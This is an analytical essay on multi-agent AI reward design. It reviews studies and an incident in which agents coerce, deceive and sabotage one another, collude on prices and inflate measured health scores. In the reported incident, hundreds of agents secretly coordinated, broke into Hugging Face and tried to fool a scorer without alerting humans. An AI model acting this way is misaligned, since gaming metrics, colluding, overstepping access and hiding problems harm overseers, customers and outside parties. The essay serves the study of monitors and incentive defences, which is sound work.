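Smith and colleagues know of no earlier study of coercion between AI agents. In one of their tests, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to coerce the other and gave it tools to impose penalties. That agent got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended without a meeting, which was worse for both sides.

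Most of these breakdowns occurred when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the target offered a compromise, the coercing agent often held out for its first choice. With failed negotiations counted as zero, coercion improved the coercing agent's average result in 9 of 18 model pairings and worsened it in 7. Fewer negotiations might have failed with more time, because these stopped after 8 turns and the others after 12. Deception was more effective. The deceiving agent got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and 13.4% ended in no deal.

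Models differed in whether they would make threats. Even when Smith and colleagues told them to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only about 0.8% of runs across all the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 0.2%. All of those threats came in the scheduling test, where the agents threatened a bad review or report.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) includes a closer match for hostage-taking. In a group that shares a resource, the researchers prompt one agent to take 25 units a month, warn the others that it will use up everything if they resist, refuse to negotiate, and carry out the threat. Because the researchers wrote the threat, the experiment can test how teammates respond, but not whether an agent would think of such a threat itself. OpenAI's o3 came closer to doing so in Yadav and colleagues' game, where its agents wrote unprompted about using information as leverage.

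Agents have also sabotaged one another without being told to. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of a Claude model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Each group had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

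All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to undo the others' work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: settlement by force, where one agent locked the others out; settlement by passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way to end the conflict; and no settlement.

Most episodes with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance test decide which language to keep, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust looked for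 measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

The experiment shows that these agents can sabotage one another, and sometimes will. They had no shared reward, so it doesn't show how *u* × *H* would affect them. The formula might not have reduced sabotage much. Only one language could win, so two of the three agents would have ended with an individual score of zero and no stake in team health. While the result was still open, each agent would have had about a one-in-three chance of winning. Sabotage that raised an agent's chance to one in two would have increased its expected reward as long as it reduced team health by less than a third.

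The agents in all these tests relied on prompts and on habits from earlier training. The clearest case of extortion learned from rewards comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which trained agents to account for their partners' learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent earned its own payoff, these agents learned to extort partners that simply adjusted towards whatever earned more. When their training also included other agents like themselves, they learned to cooperate with one another.

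A brief search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study in which agents trained on a shared reward learned to threaten team health unless their teammates met their demands. The s3 swarms and the Avalon organisations were unlikely to produce such a case, because under a fully shared reward an agent that carried out its threat would lose exactly as much as its teammates. A proper test would need a reward of *u* × *H* and agents with unequal scores that can both damage health and make demands.

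## When agents gain together by inflating the health score

Until now, *H* has stood for both the team's real condition and the number in the reward formula. In practice, that number is a measurement, such as the share of tests that pass. Agents that can influence the measurement can raise their rewards without improving the team's condition. We call it coordinated gaming when agents do this together.

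Suppose four agents each have an individual score of 1 and real team health is 0.5, so each earns 0.5. If they inflate measured health to 0.9, each earns 0.9, a gain of 0.4 per agent and 1.6 for the team. Sabotage and threats hurt a teammate, who has a reason to resist or complain, but inflating the score hurts nobody on the team. The designer is the one harmed, because the repository needs repairs that the measurement hides.

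An agent's gain is its individual score multiplied by the amount of inflation, so an agent with a score of 0.1 would gain only 0.04 if the health score were inflated by 0.4. High scorers therefore gain the most from a false measurement, although low scorers have the most leverage from threats. Making scores more equal weakens threats but doesn't remove the motive to inflate. An additive reward also leaves that motive in place, because each agent gains *w* × 0.4 whatever its own score.

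Falsifying health can also replace upkeep. Suppose the agents in the earlier averaging model can add a fixed amount *b* to measured health without effort. Equilibrium upkeep falls from 1/(*n* + 1) to (1 − *nb*)/(*n* + 1). With four agents, adding 0.1 cuts each agent's upkeep from 0.20 to 0.12, and adding 0.25 cuts it to zero. In the second case, measured health rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and each agent's reward rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while real health falls to zero. Overstating health by a fixed percentage would leave upkeep unchanged, as multiplying *H* by any constant does.

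### When hiding bad health pays

Suppose the designer sometimes discovers the falsification and then sets *H* to 0. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the expected value of *H* is 0.9 × (1 − *p*) when the agents hide the team's condition and 0.5 when they report it honestly. Hiding it gives each agent a higher expected reward if *p* is below 4/9, or about 44%. This threshold is the same for every agent with a positive individual score, because that score multiplies both values.

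In general, if real health is *H* and measured health is *M*, agents gain from hiding when *p* is below 1 − *H*/*M*. The table shows this limit when agents inflate measured health to 0.9.

| Real health | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0 | 100% |

The teams in the worst condition are the hardest to deter, because they have little to lose from a reward of zero. A designer can instead make the reward negative when it discovers falsification. If each agent gets −1, the chance of discovery needed to deter a team with a real health of 0.5 drops from 44% to 21%. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the reward would have to be below −3.1. A penalty that large would also punish members that didn't know about the falsification, and honest teams that the designer accuses by mistake.

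Correcting the measurement without a penalty does not deter the agents, because they get 0.5 if the designer catches them, the same as if they had been honest, and 0.9 otherwise. Agents may also choose a smaller lie if it is harder to detect. For example, suppose the real health is 0.5, the chance of discovery equals the amount of inflation, and agents who are caught get nothing. The agents then do best by claiming 0.75, which gives each an expected reward of 0.56, compared with 0.54 from claiming 0.9.

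If an agent exposes the falsification and the designer restores the true figure, the agent's own reward falls by 0.4 and its three teammates lose 1.2 between them. To make reporting worthwhile, the designer would have to give the agent a bonus of more than 0.4, even if its teammates did not retaliate.

### How many agents have to lie

A designer might ask the agents how healthy the team is and combine their reports. The rule for combining reports is a separate choice from the rule for how upkeep produces real health. The combining rule determines how many agents have to lie to inflate the score, and how much damage one agent can do by reporting zero. The table starts from four honest reports of 0.5.

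| Measured health is | False reports needed to reach 0.9 | Measured health if one agent reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The highest report | 1 | 0.50 |
| The median report | 3 | 0.50 |
| The average report | 4 | 0.38 |
| The lowest report | 4 | 0 |

Taking the highest report lets any one agent inflate the measurement, but no single agent can lower it. With the lowest report, inflation requires everyone to lie, but any agent can threaten to report zero and wipe out all the rewards. The median, which for four reports is the average of the middle two, offers some protection against both inflation and this threat.

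The lowest-report rule, which requires every agent to lie before the score is inflated, helps only if at least one agent is likely to be honest. Without checks, an agent never lowers its reward by reporting a higher number, so all four could end up lying without agreeing to. If false reports are penalized, an agent gains from lying under this rule only if all the others lie too. Everyone being honest is then also an equilibrium, as everyone making low effort is in a weakest-link game.

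Copies of one model may coordinate on a lie more easily than a group of people would, because they tend to make the same choices. In an experiment where Anthropic asked agents to build a game, 18 of 30 gave their code branch the same name.

### Collusion in a pricing game

Anthropic tested collusion more directly with a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Three to eight agents each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. In standard theory, a seller can take its rivals' customers by charging slightly less, so prices fall towards cost.

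Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Blocking private messages may not stop agents from coordinating if they can see one another's actions.

The agents had no shared reward, and their collusion harmed the customers, much as a false health score harms the designer. Collusion should be easier to sustain under *u* × *H*, because an agent on a team with an inflated health score gains nothing by telling the truth, whereas a seller in a cartel can gain by undercutting the others.

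Agents may also falsify a health check for reasons unrelated to reward. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same software in different languages, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's in a health check so that the rival's monitoring program wouldn't interfere with it. The agent planned to deceive a competitor rather than coordinate with one, but the plan shows that a model can treat a health check as something to manipulate.

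### When the measurement rewards appearances

Measured health can drift away from real health even if the agents never agree to deceive anyone, because training reinforces good presentation if it raises the score. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project at Stanford, Park examined how the division of a team's reward affects this drift.

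Teams of three agents, each based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, discussed coding problems and submitted a program. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model read their discussion and code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the training reward. The scoring model had no access to the tests that determined whether the program worked. Park ran those tests separately and kept the results out of training.

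Park compared three ways of turning the monitor's score into rewards. In one, every agent received the team's score. In another, the monitor graded each agent directly. The third rewarded each agent for its marginal contribution, which Park estimated by replacing that agent's part of the discussion and scoring the result again. The table shows results on new problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five training runs.

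| Training reward | Programs that passed the tests | Monitor's score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Shared team score | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Separate grade for each agent | 48% | 73% | 25 points |
| Marginal contribution | 60% | 63% | 3 points |

Teams with marginal-contribution credit solved the most problems and received a score close to their true pass rate. The other two kinds of team wrote worse programs but received higher scores. The monitor gave a score of 0.8 for one program that failed every test, and it praised the team's discussion and peer review.

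Part of the difference arises simply because teams with marginal-contribution credit wrote more working programs. Across all evaluations, programs that failed scored 0.61 on average and programs that passed scored 0.73. If every team's programs had received these average scores, the overstatement would have been 17 points for teams with the shared score and 8 points for teams with marginal-contribution credit. This accounts for 9 of the 22 points between them.

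Park also found little free riding. A simple text classifier could predict with 67–74% accuracy, from the discussion, whether the monitor had inflated the health score by more or less than usual. Park calls this a collusion test, but it shows only that certain kinds of writing occurred alongside inflated scores, and the agents may never have agreed to inflate them.

The experiment used one pair of models, one kind of task and only 50 new problems. The standard errors were 7 points for the shared score's overstatement and 8 points for the single agent's, so the results don't establish that working in a team made gaming worse. Marginal-contribution credit also required an extra evaluation for each agent in every attempt.

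None of the rewards was *u* × *H*. If the same weak monitor scored both an agent's own work and team health, its errors would multiply. Overstating each by 20% would overstate the reward by 44%. Crediting agents for their contributions could lead to a different kind of gaming if the designer has to judge who did what. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents might falsely claim credit or hide their work so that teammates can't take credit for it.

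Multiplying two measures can prevent one kind of gaming but allow another. In one of the environments that Zarov and colleagues used to train Avalon-M1-Mini, agents had to judge whether cryptographic test cases were valid or invalid. The score multiplied the pass rates on the two types. Calling every case valid scored zero, because the pass rate on invalid cases was zero. But guessing at random got about half of each type right, which earned a quarter of the available score. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a guessing program would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. They fixed such problems by subtracting what an agent could get by chance.

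### Refusing to cheat and reporting it

Whether agents expose a false measurement depends on their habits as well as their rewards. To test these habits, Zarov and colleagues took ten versions of Avalon-M1-Mini saved during its training on a fully shared reward and ran each version 30 times in each of three scenarios.

In the first scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report about a dangerous product. One agent wrote that refusing would mean giving up a bonus. In the third, agents faced pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack that would get them credit for tasks they hadn't done.

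| Scenario | Refusal to take part | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | All agents | 100% of runs | 7% of runs or fewer |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | All agents | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

In the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, reporting fell early and never recovered. In the safety-report scenario, it fell to 36–38% around step 170, returned to 68% by step 190, and fell again to 53%. The difference between the first and last versions was small enough to be due to chance.

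The agents mostly still recognised the problems. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the people running the evaluation in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but this fell to 70% by step 200. From step 186 onwards, a different version of the model played the agents that applied the pressure, so the last results in that scenario aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

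Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents reported less because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the organisation. They warn that their experiments do not isolate the cause. They also cite other research in which single agents reported less when tasks were more complex or offered more alternatives.

The high rate of refusal is encouraging for a designer who relies on agents' reports of team health. Under the lowest-report rule, one agent that refuses to lie is enough to keep the score from being inflated, but under the highest-report rule, every agent has to refuse. If each of eight agents had an independent 1% chance of lying, the chance that at least one lied would be about 8%. Another agent would then have to report the lie, which agents became less likely to do during training.

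### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents cooperating to cheat happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models by running tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

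Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from messages and transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had different tasks but shared the aim of making the automated scorer accept answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Most of those that joined hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

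Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The deception was also pointless, because most of the agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found it.

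Some agents gave up their chance of success to help the others, volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own task. Their results went to agents still working. Coordinating agents recruited many of these volunteers, often choosing ones that had nearly used up their computing allowance, and pressured some that hesitated. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt to free ride on others' work.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they appear. Many volunteers believed the scorer would reject their answer anyway because of how they had found it. One concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which thought it could still pass, cancelled a risky version of an experiment it had proposed because the risk to its own task was greater than the likely benefit to the group.

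No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents didn't see it as their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few agents refused to join the attack, and others objected to particular tactics. Wijk and colleagues had only six days and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, so they may have missed exceptions.

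Each of these agents had its own score during the test, so the incident shows that agents can cooperate to deceive a scorer even without a shared reward such as *u* × *H*. Under that formula, they would also have had a direct reason to do so, because a single false measurement would have raised all their rewards.

### Why agents might give up their own scores

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed earlier training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised ways to communicate, usually after one agent came across notes another had left. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from training with the tool, where collaboration helps, and that training then reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data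 they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

This could explain why the agents looked for one another, but it doesn't fully explain why some gave up their own scores. One hypothesis is that OpenAI had trained them on a group reward. Suppose each of five agents receives the group's total number of correct answers as its reward. If one agent gives up its own answer to get information that lets two teammates solve tasks they would otherwise have failed, the total rises by one. Its own reward also rises, so training reinforces the sacrifice. The habit might then persist in a test where each agent has its own score.

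OpenAI's accounts confirm multi-agent training but don't describe how the company divided the rewards. Avalon-M1-Mini provides some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because Zarov and colleagues trained it on a group reward. In the scenario where two crew members had to leave so that the air would last, the agents chosen by lot left 61% of the time at step 50 and 68% at step 200, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model was much smaller than a leading company's models and had far less reinforcement learning.

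A group reward would also have to be able to reinforce complete sacrifices, since those are what the hypothesis is meant to explain. Training on *u* × *H* could reinforce only partial ones, because an agent that gives up its whole individual score receives zero reward, however much the team benefits.

Deference is a rival explanation. Companies train some agents as subagents, which carry out assignments from a coordinating agent. An agent with this training might treat a request on a message board as an instruction and follow it, even if doing so ruins its own task. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers this kind of training an important reason the agents deferred to one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but continued after another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

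The agents' situation may explain much of the rest. An agent that expects to score zero loses nothing by helping, and one with an impossible task might benefit from any general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives; 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail.

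Agents should have made sacrifices when they expected a large benefit to the group if a group reward was the cause, or when another agent asked if the cause was deference. In the record, some of the earliest volunteers acted on their own initiative and described their actions as altruistic, while many later ones responded to recruiters. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model, one on a group reward and one on individual rewards, and give both the same tasks with separate scores.

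Comparing companies also doesn't show whether agents would coordinate without subagent training. Anthropic's agents fought over a shared piece of software instead of cooperating, but Anthropic had given them conflicting goals. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinating across separate evaluations through public code repositories, but Anthropic may use similar subagent training.

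### Measuring health independently

The most direct remedy is to measure health in a way that the agents can't change. Zarov and colleagues assumed that agents could alter anything in their own workspace, so they kept the correct answers outside it. An external server compared the tools and test files with a record made at the start, and did so again after grading, before giving any credit.

During training, the researchers made 305 fixes across 114 sets of environments, and when they closed one loophole, agents often moved to another. In one coding environment, after the researchers removed the solutions from the project's history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions found them online. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

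A score can be wrong even if agents can't tamper with the monitor. Park's agents couldn't, but those trained on the shared score still earned 25 points more than their programs deserved. The health score should therefore depend as much as possible on whether the repository works, rather than on how well the agents describe their upkeep.

If thoroughly checking every attempt would take too many resources, the designer can check a random sample. In the example with a real health of 0.5 and a reported health of 0.9, suppose detected falsification earns a reward of zero. A check that always detects falsification then has to cover at least 44% of attempts to remove the gain from falsifying. If the check detects falsification only 80% of the time, it has to cover 56%, or 26% if the reward for detected falsification is −1. The designer should choose the sample after the work is finished, so that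 agents can't know which attempts will be checked and behave differently on them.

Another option is to have a second model look for cheating. Anderson argues that this doesn't solve the problem as long as cheating earns high rewards, because agents are under pressure to cheat more subtly or collude with the second model. Anderson also recommends that the second model be different from the agents' model, ideally from another family, since copies of the same model may fail together.

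The objection is weaker when a monitor alerts people instead of setting the reward. OpenAI had not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on the tests involved in the incident. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well they would catch a new kind of cheating.

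### Paying agents to report

OpenAI is expanding training rewards for agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. An agent with an impossible task could then earn a reward without cheating, which addresses one cause of the incident. Zarov and colleagues plan to test rewards for reporting problems to people outside the team. Neither group has published evidence on whether such rewards would stop a team from inflating a shared measurement.

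The size of the bonus needed depends on how the designer adds it to *u* × *H*. In the example with four agents, a separate bonus has to be more than 0.4. If the designer adds the bonus to the individual score before multiplying by health, exposing the team's poor condition also shrinks the bonus. It then has to be more than 0.8, because (1 + 0.8) × 0.5 is 0.9.

Agents also need a reason not to make false accusations. Suppose a correct report earns a bonus of 1 and a false one brings a penalty of 0.5. An agent then gains on average by reporting suspected falsification if it is more than one-third sure. A larger bonus encourages reports based on weaker evidence, while a larger penalty discourages some correct reports.

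Punishing the team makes teammates more likely to retaliate. If the designer rewards the reporter according to real health but gives its three teammates nothing, they lose 2.7 in total. If they could transfer rewards freely, they could offer the reporter up to 2.7 to stay silent. The reporter's bonus would have to exceed 3.1 to beat that offer and cover its own loss of 0.4.

But a bonus that large would make it profitable to stage a falsification. Four honest agents earn 2 in total. If they inflate the measurement and then one reports it, the reporter earns 0.5 plus the bonus and the others earn nothing, so the team gains if the bonus exceeds 1.5. No bonus can prevent both bribery and staging when agents can transfer rewards freely, because the team earns more from an undetected lie than from honesty.

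Agents usually can't transfer rewards, so a bonus between 0.4 and 1.5 could still work. The designer would also have to deny the bonus to any agent that helped falsify the measurement. Otherwise, under the highest-report rule, a single agent could submit a false report and then collect the bonus for exposing it.
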